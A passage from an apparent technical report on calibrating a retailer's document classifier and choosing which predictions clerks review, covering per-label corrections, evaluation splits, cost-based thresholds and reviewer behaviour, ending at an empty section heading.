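Any correction can be fitted separately for each label. Panchenko, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2022) did this with several corrections in *Class-wise and reduced calibration methods*. In one of their tests, which resembles the retailer's task, a network sorts scanned documents into 16 types. Using a separate temperature for each predicted label, rather than one for all labels, lowered the ECE by 27%, from 0.029 to 0.021.

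Splitting by label doesn't always pay. The separate temperatures lowered ECE on all four real datasets, though on film reviews the change was well within the noise. With isotonic regression, which fits a rising staircase to the verdicts, splitting made ECE slightly worse on three datasets and 38% worse on the fourth. A flexible curve needs a lot of verdicts, and splitting leaves fewer for each label. On the scanned documents, isotonic regression without any splitting had the lower ECE anyway, at 0.008. (This is ordinary ECE, which gives little credit for fixing a rare label.)

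A separate temperature for the retailer's chargebacks has the same weakness as a blend of log-odds. In a calculation with only two labels, a temperature of 2.8 would lower the confidence for the genuine notice from 0.97 to 0.78, but a fee invoice at 0.999 would only fall to 0.92 and would still pass.

Splitting the data by label becomes impractical with hundreds of labels. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) gives the example of 25,000 checked images across 1,000 classes, which leaves 25 per class. The paper instead fits one calibrator to all the predictions, regardless of label, to estimate whether each is correct. On those 1,000 classes, histogram binning done this way gave one family of networks an ECE of 0.55%, compared with 7.49% when each class had its own calibrator. On questions sorted into ten topics, it cut a text classifier's ECE from 19.6% to 0.6%,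 while scaling with a single temperature only reduced it to 12.4%.

But a shared calibrator can't learn that chargebacks are the problem. If invoices and chargebacks are equally likely to get a confidence near 0.97, the accuracy there is about 0.954, and invoices determine nearly all of that figure. The calibrator would return 0.95 for both labels, and the retailer would accept both. The paper warns that the approach is unlikely to improve calibration class by class.

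The blend is a compromise between correcting each label separately and correcting all labels together. It needs only one number per label, which smoothing keeps reasonable when there are few checks, and all the labels can share the weight on the raw confidence. This is the best argument for choosing it over these better-tested methods, but it applies only while checks are scarce.

### How many verdicts each correction needs

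Khan and Misri, whose test of Laya showed how a shared temperature can make calibration worse, also compared these corrections on the same data. They fitted each correction separately to each group of questions, using four fifths of the items for fitting and measuring ECE on the remaining fifth, and rotated until every item had been tested.

One of the corrections, Platt scaling, fits a straight line to the log-odds:

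$$\log\frac{b}{1-b} = \alpha\log\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

The blend of log-odds is the special case where $\alpha = \lambda$ and $\beta = (1-\lambda)\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. Platt scaling instead fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the verdicts.

| Correction, one per group | Average ECE on the items used to fit it | Average ECE on other items | Verdicts needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.074 | 0.078 | 10 |
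| Platt scaling | 0.035 | 0.046 | 20 |
| Histogram binning | 0.000 | 0.076 | 40 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.000 | 0.074 | 80 |

The last column gives the smallest number tested that cut the original ECE of 0.143 by at least 35%. Temperature scaling had nearly reached its best result with 10 verdicts per group, and Platt scaling overtook it at about 40. Binning and isotonic regression have an ECE of zero on the items used to fit them because they return the accuracy of those items, so a fair test needs other items. In a group of 25 items, isotonic regression gave every item a confidence of exactly 0 or 1, and a review threshold would treat the 1s as certain.

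Platt scaling's lead is consistent with *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of about 2,000 experiments on tabular data and images, in which smooth curves generally did better than binning. Binning had the better ECE in the many-class study, but that study still recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression when the confidences have to rank predictions, because binning gives whole groups of predictions the same confidence.

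Small samples also make ECE unreliable. When Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model for the group of 25, its ECE exceeded 0.195 one time in twenty, so the measured 0.154 is no evidence of miscalibration. The retailer also had few chargeback checks, only 40, but the difference between a confidence of 0.95 and an observed accuracy of 0.60 is about ten standard errors.

A correction's effect on which answers a system accepts depends on how the threshold is set. With a fixed threshold of 0.9 for everything, Laya answered 34.0% of the items and got 16.0% of those wrong. After group temperatures were applied, it answered 29.0% and got 5.8% of those wrong. When Khan and Misri instead chose thresholds to allow 10% of errors, group temperatures had almost no advantage over separate thresholds on the original confidences.

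Neither approach reliably kept the error within the 10% target. Over ten random splits of the data, separate thresholds met the target four times and the group temperatures never did. In the group with the most options, 12% of the accepted answers were wrong with separate thresholds and 15% with the group temperatures.

The corrections also did worse on data unlike the data used to fit them. The items came from seven sets, and when Khan and Misri left out each set in turn while fitting, the group temperatures helped less and made ECE worse on two of the seven. When they repeated the comparison on 33 versions of the model, group temperatures helped 31 of them if the test items were chosen at random, but only 21 if they came from a set left out of the fitting. In another test, they put the text into capital letters, which raised average ECE from 0.170 to 0.260. Histogram binning fitted on the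 normal text lowered it to 0.169, and binning fitted on the capitals lowered it to 0.116.

One language model wrote and labelled all these items, so even the left-out sets were more alike than real documents from different companies would be. The numbers of verdicts in the table are best taken as orders of magnitude.

### A test on later documents

The retailer needs a test that resembles the way it will use the correction, on documents that arrive after the correction is fixed:

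1. At the end of May, compute the label accuracies, the raw weight and any thresholds from the verdicts so far, and then leave them alone.
2. Apply them to June's predictions, and check a new random sample of these. Afterwards add June's verdicts, refit, and test on July.
3. In a separate test, leave out all documents from some suppliers while fitting, and test only on those suppliers.
4. On the same documents, score the raw confidence and the label accuracy alone.
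5. For each label, report the number of checks, the accuracy, the average confidence, the Brier score and the number of high-confidence errors.

Business documents repeat too much for a random fifth of the verdicts to make a good test set, though that would be easier. Gupta (2026; a different Gupta), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, measured this repetition in 1.26 million purchase records from the states of California and Washington. In a random split, about 61% of the test records had a description that also appeared in the training data. On the California records, the best of the simple classifiers was right on 56.0% of descriptions it had seen in training and on 31.9% of new ones. Its overall accuracy, the figure usually reported, was 45.9%, well above its accuracy on new descriptions.

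A random split can even hide which of two methods is better. On a random split of the Washington records, copying the code of the most similar known purchase was 87.5% accurate, and a fine-tuned transformer was 87.1% accurate. When Gupta split the records by date, supplier or distinct description, the transformer led by 2.3 to 3.6 points. A random split can also mislead when testing a correction. Fee invoices from one template would be in both the fitting and test data, so the retailer would be testing the correction on copies of the documents used to fit it.

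Splitting by date leaves some repeats in the test. About half of the California records from the last year had descriptions from earlier years. It makes sense to keep the repeats, because the retailer's classifier will also go on seeing old templates, and to report the results on new templates separately. Documents from new suppliers may be harder to classify than documents from later dates. The same California classifier was right on 41.0% of the records from the last year and on 33.7% of those from suppliers missing from its training data, although the two figures were nearly equal on the Washington records.

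Gupta also compared the benchmark with live use. Reviewers at three organisations accepted 32.4% of 1,084 suggestions for purchases that had no earlier match, close to the benchmark figure of 31.9% for new descriptions. Gupta founded the company that makes the product, and the suggestions were not a random sample, so the agreement supports the benchmark only modestly.

### Reading the results label by label

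Suppose the retailer checks every prediction in June. Of the 4,000 invoice predictions, 97% are right, and of the 200 chargeback predictions, 65% are right, a little below May's estimate of 0.70. Of the 120 wrong invoices, 50 have a raw confidence of 0.90 or more. Another 30 lie between 0.833 and 0.90, where the blend lets invoices through. Nearly all the chargebacks are above 0.90. With the same averages and spreads of confidence as in the calculation of the best raw weight, the results are:

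| Confidence used | Brier, chargeback | Brier, invoice | Brier, all | Wrong answers accepted | Documents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.328 | 0.0270 | 0.0413 | 120 | 500 |
| Label accuracy alone | 0.230 | 0.0291 | 0.0387 | 120 | 200 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 0.261 | 0.0271 | 0.0382 | 80 | 400 |

The blend has the best overall Brier score but is not the best on either label. Label accuracy alone is better for chargebacks, and raw confidence is very slightly better for invoices. These two baselines accept the same number of wrong answers, but 70 of those accepted with raw confidence are chargebacks, while all of those accepted with label accuracy alone are invoices. The equal totals are therefore misleading if a missed dispute costs more than a misfiled invoice. Taking the lower of the raw and blended confidence would accept only 50 wrong answers, but the clerk would have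 to read 700 documents.

In practice the retailer would check only a sample. An audit of one invoice in ten would find about 5 of the 50 confident errors, but could easily find 2 or 9 by chance. Telling such methods apart takes several months of testing on invoices, but would take only one month on chargebacks.

The table uses the Brier score because ECE can be perfect even when every prediction gets the same confidence, and label accuracy alone gives the same confidence to every prediction with the same label. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score and log loss as its main measures for the same reason.

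Overall figures are also a poor guide to rare labels. Panchenko and colleagues prove that if a classifier is overconfident almost everywhere, its ECE can't be much larger than its error rate. At 95% accuracy that caps it at about 0.05, however badly the classifier does on a rare label. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) reports separate Brier scores in a study of models that detect medical conditions, and they were much worse for patients who had the condition than for those who didn't. (That study groups patients by the true answer, whereas the retailer should group by predicted label.)

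### When correct answers hide the errors

A Brier score for a single label still mixes right and wrong answers, and the right ones usually far outnumber the wrong. Take two classifiers, each tested on 100 documents:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 97, all at 0.99 | 3, all at 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.029 |
| Classifier B | 90, all at 0.90 | 10, all at 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |

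Classifier A is better on both measures. But with a threshold of 0.90, the clerk sees all ten of B's mistakes and none of A's three.

Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) compared real text classifiers in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*. They found that fine-tuned transformers were more accurate than logistic regression, a simple and usually well-calibrated method, but markedly overconfident. The transformers sometimes looked better calibrated by ECE and the Brier score, because their many correct answers outweighed their confident errors. The paper proposes a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong answers within each range of confidence. The transformers did considerably worse on this score.

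A simpler version without ranges averages the squared error separately over the right and wrong answers, then takes the mean of the two averages. It gives 0.49 for A and 0.19 for B. This version is useful for comparing classifiers but not for choosing a raw weight. A confidence of 0.5 on every document would score 0.25, better than A, so tuning for a low score would push confidences towards 0.5 whether or not the answers were right. The ordinary Brier score is safer for fitting, with high-confidence errors counted separately.

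### Matching the correction to the data

How well a correction can be estimated for a label depends on the number of recent random checks. The table gives rough guidance and counts only checks made since the last known change in the classifier or its documents.

| Recent checks | Suitable correction | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 for a label | Smoothed label accuracy, used in a blend with a shared raw weight | Arithmetic only; the starting guess matters more than the checks |
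| 10 to 40 for a label | The same blend, or a temperature for each label if the log has all the scores | Laya for temperatures; no direct test of the blend |
| 40 to 150 for a label | Platt scaling for each label, or a separate threshold for each | Laya, with groups of questions instead of labels |
| Several hundred for a label | Histogram binning within the label, 50 to 150 checks per bin | Gupta and Ramdas's guarantee, if the data stay the same |
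| Thousands in all, but few for each of many labels | One calibrator for all labels, with extra checks on suspect labels | The many-class study, for ordinary calibration only |
| None since a change | No correction can be trusted; check new predictions first | The April chargebacks |

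## Deciding which answers people should review

So far the retailer has used a review threshold of 0.90 without a reason for choosing it. The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs, what a review costs, and how often the clerk reviewing the answers is also wrong.

### A threshold from costs

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, compares the expected cost of accepting an answer with the expected cost of reviewing it. Let $q$ be the probability that the answer is correct and $r$ the probability that it is still wrong after review. Accepting costs $(1-q)\,C_{\text{error}}$ on average. Reviewing costs $C_{\text{review}} + r\,C_{\text{error}}$. Review is cheaper when

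$$C_{\text{review}} + r\,C_{\text{error}} < (1-q)\,C_{\text{error}}$$

and dividing by the cost of an error gives the rule:

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

Suppose that 5% of reviewed answers are still wrong, a review costs 1 unit, and an error costs 20. The threshold is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90, the one the retailer already uses.

The simplest way to apply the rule is to use each label's accuracy as $q$. At May's estimated accuracy of 0.70, 60 of the 200 chargeback predictions are wrong, and accepting them all costs 60 × 20 = 1,200. Having the clerk read all 200 costs 200, and the 10 remaining errors cost another 200, so review saves 800 a month. Invoice predictions are 97% right, well above the threshold, so all 4,000 are accepted without review, including 120 errors. Those errors cost 2,400, but reading every invoice would cost 4,000 before counting any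 remaining errors.

The invoices also show a weakness in the rule. If 5% of reviewed answers are always wrong, then reading the invoices would raise the number of errors from 120 to 200. It seems more natural to assume that the clerk catches a fixed share $d$ of the errors and spoils nothing. Review then pays when

$$q < 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{d\,C_{\text{error}}}$$

If a clerk catches five in six errors, cutting 60 to 10, the threshold is 0.94. The decisions for both labels stay the same. Lonkar, whose paper is purely theoretical, notes that a real version may have to account for errors that reviewers introduce, differences in their skill, and queues.

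The costs can also differ between labels. The original rule gives a threshold of 0.93 for chargebacks if a missed dispute costs 50, and 0.75 for invoices if a misfiled invoice costs 5. Lonkar therefore concludes that no single threshold suits every kind of answer.

If the reviewer never errs, the rule reduces to the one Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability is on, so the blend's 0.835 for a chargeback is good enough here.

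The Bureau of Labor Statistics described a more empirical approach in slides from 2019. For each possible threshold, it uses the machine's code above the threshold and a person's code below it, and compares the results with trusted codes. It then picks the threshold with the best overall quality. This accounts for human mistakes without estimating $r$, but it ignores the time reviewers spend.

### Why a whole label can go to review

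The blend adds the same amount, $(1-\lambda)a$, to every prediction of a label, so it finds errors well when they are concentrated in one label but poorly when they are spread out. If the 60 wrong chargebacks had been 60 extra wrong invoices instead, the accuracy of "invoice" would have fallen by 1.5 points and the blended confidences by 0.75 points, which would have changed hardly any decisions.

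The blend can't exceed $\lambda + (1-\lambda)a$, so with a review threshold $t$, every prediction of a label goes to the clerk if

$$a < \frac{t-\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

For $t = 0.90$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, this happens when a label's accuracy is below 0.80. At $\lambda = 0.77$, it happens only below 0.57, and a chargeback with a raw confidence of 0.97 would get 0.908 and pass. The Brier score for invoices was nearly the same at both weights, but if the retailer used one weight for both labels, whether the clerk sees the chargebacks at all would depend on which weight it chose.

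After a smaller drop in accuracy, the blend can still leave confidence too high to trigger a review, even at $\lambda = 0.5$. For a label with 200 predictions, an accuracy of 0.84 and a typical raw confidence of 0.97, the blend gives 0.905, so the retailer accepts the predictions. The 32 errors cost 640, while reading all 200 documents would have cost 400. The version of the blend that removes the label's average overconfidence would give about 0.84 and send the predictions to review.

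*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that a weighted average of two probabilities is correct when one of two cases applies, nobody knows which, and each number is the right probability for its own case. Suppose 50 of May's 200 chargeback predictions are the payment processor's fee invoices, all wrongly labelled, and the other 150 are right 93% of the time. The correct average is 0.75 × 0.93 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.70, which is the label accuracy. Label accuracy already averages over both cases, so averaging it again with the raw confidence makes the result too high.

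Tammet and colleagues also show that two formulas can lead to the same decisions at one threshold and still give quite different probabilities. If an error cost the retailer 10 instead of 20, the threshold would be 0.85. A chargeback prediction with an original confidence of 0.97 would still go to the clerk under the ordinary blend, but would now be accepted under the log-odds blend, which gives it a probability of 0.897.

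Errors cluster by label in at least one large dataset. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, studied a model that answers preset questions about Texas police crash reports and gives each answer a probability. Sixteen of the questions are yes-or-no, such as whether a driver was using a phone. A "yes" works like a predicted label, and its label accuracy is the share of "yes" answers that are right. This share was 90% over all the questions when measured against 2,416 human judgments and weighted to represent the reports as a whole. But it was only 42% for driving the wrong way, 33% for intentional acts and 29% for not wearing a seat belt.

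Rafe and Das then calculated how many "yes" answers a person must read so that 90% of the ones accepted without review are right. Over all the questions together, the answer was 0.8%. Taken one at a time, six of the 16 questions needed no review, while the three weak ones needed between 64% and 72%. An agency that relied on the overall figure would read almost nothing and accept a lot of false seat-belt reports. (The figures for seat belts and intentional acts are shaky, since each had only five true cases in the sample.)

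A target for the overall error rate has the same weakness. If the retailer allowed up to 5% of accepted answers to be wrong, it could accept all its June predictions without the clerk's review, because only 4.5% of them were wrong. Yet 35% of the chargeback predictions were wrong.

### The clerk's month

We can use the costs above to calculate what each way of using confidence would cost in June. The last two columns assume that 5% of the documents the clerk reads still have the wrong label afterwards.

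| Confidence used, threshold 0.90 | Documents read | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong after review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 190 | 0 | 3,800 |
| Raw confidence | 500 | 120 | 25 | 3,400 |
| Label accuracy alone | 200 | 120 | 10 | 2,800 |
| Blend, λ = 0.5 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 2,400 |
| Lower of raw and blended | 700 | 50 | 35 | 2,400 |

Reviewing by raw confidence saves little, because the clerk spends the month on doubtful invoices while the wrong chargebacks go through. The blend costs 1,000 less and takes less of the clerk's time.

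The last two rows tie because review breaks even on the 300 invoices with a raw confidence between 0.833 and 0.90, where one in ten is wrong. If the clerk instead catches five in six errors and introduces none, reviewing these invoices saves 200, and taking the lower of the two confidences is better.

### A threshold or a budget

A threshold fixes the standard an answer has to meet and lets the workload vary. A budget fixes the workload, and the clerk reads the most doubtful documents until the time runs out. Here are June's predictions again, divided into groups and sorted by how often they were wrong:

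| Group | Documents | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebacks | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Invoices below 0.833 | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Invoices from 0.833 to 0.90 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Invoices at 0.90 or above | 3,500 | 50 | 1.4% |

If the clerk can read only 200 documents, the clerk should read the chargebacks. Any further documents would come from the second group, where a review prevents an average loss of 4 and costs 2, counting the clerk's own errors. The retailer therefore gains 2 units for every extra document, up to 400. With a budget of 1,000, the clerk would also read 300 invoices from the last group, at a loss of about 1.7 each. The retailer can use the cost rule to tell whether a budget is too small or too large.

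The two approaches differ most when the data change. Suppose the processor sends another 100 fee invoices and the classifier labels them all chargebacks. With the blend and its threshold, the clerk has 500 documents to read instead of 400. With a budget of 400, the clerk reads the new documents in place of 100 doubtful invoices, and the retailer unknowingly accepts perhaps 20 more errors.

The workload can change much more than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assigned 90% of occupation codes automatically in survey year 2019 but only 65% in 2020, so the share left to people rose from 10% to 35%. BLS used the same type of neural network in both years. The 2020 data may have included more unfamiliar cases, or the agency may have raised the threshold for assigning codes automatically.

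If reviewers can't absorb such a swing, a queue builds up. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models this for social media, where the numbers of posts and available moderators both change over time. Sending a post to a moderator delays every post behind it and the verdicts from which the classifier learns. The paper's algorithm weighs these delays against the harm from unreviewed posts. Fraud teams often limit the number of cases sent for review. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), human experts see only the alerts raised by a screening model. The experiments set the volume of alerts by letting the model flag either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications.

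Lonkar combines the two approaches by considering only thresholds that keep the workload within capacity and critical errors within fixed limits, then choosing the one with the lowest expected cost. If no threshold meets both conditions, the system doesn't qualify to run on its own. Lonkar warns against relaxing the threshold after seeing the test errors.

Whichever approach the retailer takes, it should set aside time for the random audit first, because the $q$ in the cost rule comes from that audit. The audit would be a waste by the cost rule's own standard, since 400 randomly chosen invoices contain only about 12 errors. The Bureau of Labor Statistics slides also recommend holding back a sample of cases and reassessing continually.

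### Comment moderators and the limits of uncertainty

Research on online comments had already turned from how accurate the classifier is to how accurate the classifier and its reviewers are together. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, assumed that moderators can read a fixed share $\alpha$ of all comments and never make mistakes. They defined review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments that the model had got wrong. Each such comment becomes a right answer, so

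$$\text{accuracy after review} = \text{accuracy before} + \alpha \times \text{review efficiency}$$

For the retailer in June, accuracy before review is 95.5%. With raw confidence, the clerk reads 11.9% of the documents at an efficiency of 14%, which raises accuracy to 97.1%. With the blend, the clerk reads 9.5% of the documents at an efficiency of 27.5%, which raises accuracy to 98.1%.

Kivlichan and colleagues compared sending moderators the comments that look most toxic with sending those the model is least sure about, whose predicted probability of toxicity is closest to 0.5. Sending the uncertain comments generally made better use of the moderators, and they reported a gain in review efficiency of more than 30 percentage points. On comments like those in the training data, it also improved the combined system of model and moderators more than any change of model did. With large review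 budgets, though, sending the most toxic-looking comments found more errors per review.

They trained the models on Wikipedia discussions and also tested them on comments from about 50 news sites, to deliberately shift the distribution. A standard model's AUROC for telling toxic from harmless comments fell from 0.97 to 0.78, but its accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3% and its Brier score improved. Both improved because only 2.5% of the news comments were toxic, against 9.6% on Wikipedia, so a model that called every news comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. Sending the most toxic-looking comments for review also overtook the other method at a smaller review budget on the news comments than on Wikipedia.

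Choosing the least certain answers for review still misses confident mistakes like the fee invoices, a problem Kivlichan and colleagues acknowledge. A model that relies on surface cues may confidently flag a harmless comment for containing a slur that the targeted group has reclaimed.

*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) treats the choice as an optimisation problem. For a yes-or-no question where the probability of "yes" is $p$, the system accepts "no" when $p$ is below a lower threshold and "yes" when it is above an upper one, and people decide the cases in between. The more likely answer is wrong with probability $\min(p, 1-p)$, so one review prevents that many errors on average. To get the most right answers from a fixed budget, people should therefore review the cases where $p$ is nearest 0.5.

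Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time and tried 900 pairs of thresholds. For each budget, they recorded the best F1 score, which combines precision and recall. When most probabilities were near 0 or 1, split evenly between the two, reviewing 20% of the cases gave an F1 of about 0.93, and each further increase in the budget added less. The gains also shrink in the retailer's table, where the first 200 reviews find 70 errors, the next 200 find 40, and the next 300 find 30.

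The framework assumes calibrated probabilities and perfect reviewers. Muric and Minton also applied it to their company's system for matching records and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with less than 3% of the pairs reviewed. They had no correct answers for those pairs, so the figure assumes that the system's own probabilities were right. The retailer's classifier had an average raw confidence of 0.95 on June's 200 chargebacks, which implies 10 errors, but there were 70. With these raw confidences, the framework would send the clerk to the doubtful invoices first. The method is sound if the retailer uses corrected probabilities.

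### A learned score for bookkeepers

The study closest to the retailer's situation comes from an accounting platform, where a model assigns each transaction details such as a vendor and an account, and a bookkeeper confirms or corrects them. Sinha and Pandey trained a set of decision trees on six months of these decisions to predict whether the bookkeeper would confirm the details. The trees used the model's raw confidence, past confirmation rates for the vendor, category and business, how unusual the amount was for that vendor, and whether the model had predicted a vendor and an account at all.

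On businesses absent from its training data, the learned score had an AUROC of 0.845 for telling corrected from confirmed predictions, compared with 0.662 for raw confidence. A second test simulated people reviewing the 20% of transactions with the lowest scores while the system accepted the rest. The accepted transactions included 29.1% of all corrections with the learned score and 36.3% with raw confidence.

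Sinha and Pandey also report that 92.5% of the transactions selected by the learned score needed correcting. Out of every 10,000 transactions, people review 2,000, and 1,850 of those need correcting. That is 70.9% of all corrections, so about 2,610 of the 10,000 need correcting.

| How the 2,000 are chosen | Corrections found | Share of reviews that find one | Corrections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
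| At random | 520 | 26% | 80% |
| Lowest raw confidence | 1,660 | 83% | 36.3% |
| Lowest learned score | 1,850 | 92.5% | 29.1% |
| Perfect ranking | 2,000 | 100% | 23% |

The 92.5% is less impressive compared with the 83% for raw confidence. On the other hand, even a perfect ranking would miss 23% of the corrections with this budget, so the learned score achieves a little over half of the possible improvement.

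But these figures don't fit well with the AUROC. If the least confident fifth of the transactions contained 64% of the corrections and few confirmed transactions, raw confidence would normally have an AUROC of nearly 0.8. It could be as low as 0.662 only if, among the remaining transactions, the corrected ones had higher confidence than the confirmed ones in roughly nine pairs out of ten. That is possible but would be very strange, so the 83% is best treated as a rough figure.

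Sinha and Pandey's results suggest that the improvement comes mainly from the information the trees use besides the confidence, though they attribute it to calibration rather than to the amount of information. When the review budget is fixed, only the order of the scores determines which answers people review, and ordinary recalibration hardly changes that order. When they recalibrated the raw confidence by itself, its AUROC was still only 0.672.

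It is harder to say which piece of information matters. The study doesn't report a test without the category history, which is the closest equivalent to the retailer's label accuracy. The business history can't have contributed to the test results, because the test businesses were new and the score used the overall confirmation rate instead. The remaining candidates are the vendor and category histories, the amounts, the two indicators, and the trees' ability to combine all of these with the confidence. Nobody has tried the routing on live work either, since Sinha and Pandey left a randomised trial to a later study. A bookkeeper's confirmation also doesn't prove that a prediction was right, because some of the reviewers in the study were unreliable.

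*Pre-Inference Routing for Cost-Efficient Document Field Extraction* (2026) also found that extra information helped predict which documents would be hard for a system to read. On receipts, a model with 13 features had an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.551 for the text-recognition software's confidence alone, which is barely better than chance. A simple model based on the text did as well as the 13-feature model, so elaborate features may be unnecessary. But no model trained on one type of document worked on another, which suggests that other learned scores may also fail when the data change.

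The retailer could also record the sender along with the label. If the processor's 50 fee invoices are all wrong and the other 150 chargeback predictions are 93% right, only the 50 fall below the threshold of 0.90. Reading them saves 900 a month, slightly more than the 800 from reading all 200, for a quarter of the work. The saving depends on the wrong predictions still coming from that sender. If another supplier starts to send similar invoices, a clerk who reads every chargeback will see them at once, but under a rule based on senders they will go unread until an audit finds them.

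## How reviewers respond to confidence and to past accuracy

The June costs assumed that 5% of the documents the clerk reads still have the wrong label afterwards, whatever the clerk's screen shows. In practice the screen shows the label "chargeback" and perhaps a number beside it, and both can sway the clerk's decision. Nobody seems to have tested the blend on reviewers, but experiments have studied its two ingredients, a confidence for the individual item and a record of past accuracy. Most participants were students or online workers, so the results are a better guide to the direction of the effects than to their size for a practised clerk.

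### Confidence on the screen

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. The participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer marked with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answers. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence matched the outcome on eight puzzles (high when right, low when wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the confidence matched and by 2 points where it didn't.

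People erred in both directions. An index of how readily they gave up a right answer for wrong advice was 0.14 when the AI had low confidence and 0.46 when it had high confidence. The index for the opposite mistake, sticking to a wrong answer after right advice, was 0.53 at high confidence and 5.96 at low. (Above 1, the mistake is more common than the right response.)

A fee invoice labeled "chargeback" with 0.97 confidence is an example of the first kind of trap. But the experiment is weaker evidence about recalibration than it seems. Fregosi and colleagues call confidence calibrated when it matches the outcome of each item, which requires sorting correct answers from incorrect ones almost perfectly. Ordinary calibration doesn't require any sorting. Everyone also got the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles with misleading confidence may have been harder.

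In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested calibration in the usual sense. In one experiment, 150 people saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers, rated how likely they were to approve a loan, and could revise the rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and one version of the predictions. Calibration cut the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. But it hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the predictions, and it didn't change how much they said they trusted the model.

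A further correction did change behaviour. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh risks, people treat high probabilities as lower than stated. In Nizri and colleagues' formula, a stated 0.95 feels like 0.86 and a stated 0.70 like 0.60. The researchers therefore exaggerated the calibrated numbers to offset this effect, and in both experiments people followed the exaggerated numbers more closely than the plain calibrated ones. This is a measure of how closely people followed the predictions, not of how well their decisions turned out.

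Their formula would display a true 0.70 as about 0.85. The retailer's blend happens to do much the same, giving 0.835 to chargeback predictions that are right about 70% of the time. Fregosi and colleagues mention earlier work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that overstated its confidence sometimes improved people's decisions, but they warn that this is risky when users can't see the mismatch. The retailer especially needs to avoid exaggerated confidence on documents that are in the clerk's pile because their label is often wrong.

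### Past accuracy on the screen

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a controlled study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling users how well an AI performs. Users made better decisions when they were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects or explain how similarity was defined, so the result is a good reason to try such a display but doesn't show how much it would help.

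A record of accuracy on similar cases, such as one kept by sender, can separate cases that share a label. When the classifier predicts "chargeback" for both a fee invoice and a genuine chargeback notice, label accuracy gives both the same 0.70. About ten of the 40 chargeback predictions in the May audit would have been fee invoices, all of them wrong. With a record kept by sender, the clerk would see "0 of 10 right" on the next fee invoice and something above 90% on a real notice. The sender's record would still apply if the classifier started calling fee invoices "credit notes", whereas the label history for "credit note" would not cover them.

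Which similar cases reviewers see also affects how well they judge a model's classifications. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 people judged a model's classifications of Kannada, a script used in southern India. Examples chosen for the features that mattered to the classification helped non-experts spot errors, and they decided faster and more accurately than with ordinary nearest neighbours.

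In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) report the experiment that comes closest to showing people each label's accuracy. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw the answers of a simulated AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some also saw warnings on the kinds of item where it did badly. For example, they might be told that the model was 20% accurate for this type of review, or that it confused two classes 80% of the time. Each person labelled 30 items: 20 ordinary items, which the AI got right 95% of the time, five from a group it got right 40% of the time, and five from a group it got right 20% of the time.

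People who saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time. On each of the three tasks, people who saw the warnings were not significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the AI's answers. The warnings helped most clearly with two kinds of woodpecker that the AI confused. People who saw the AI's answers without a warning were less accurate on these birds than people working alone, and adding the warning eliminated that loss.

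In the fake-review task, the warnings had no measurable effect on the reviews that carried them, even though anyone who reversed the AI's answer on reviews with more than three exclamation marks would have been right 80% of the time. Participants working alone were right only 56% of the time, so presumably they didn't know what to do with the warning. By contrast, people could tell the woodpeckers apart once they looked. The retailer's clerk should likewise be able to recognise an invoice for dispute fees when given a reason to suspect one. It would help if the warning named the confusion, with wording based on the log: "16 of the last 40 were wrong, mostly invoices for dispute fees."

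### Probabilities against explanations

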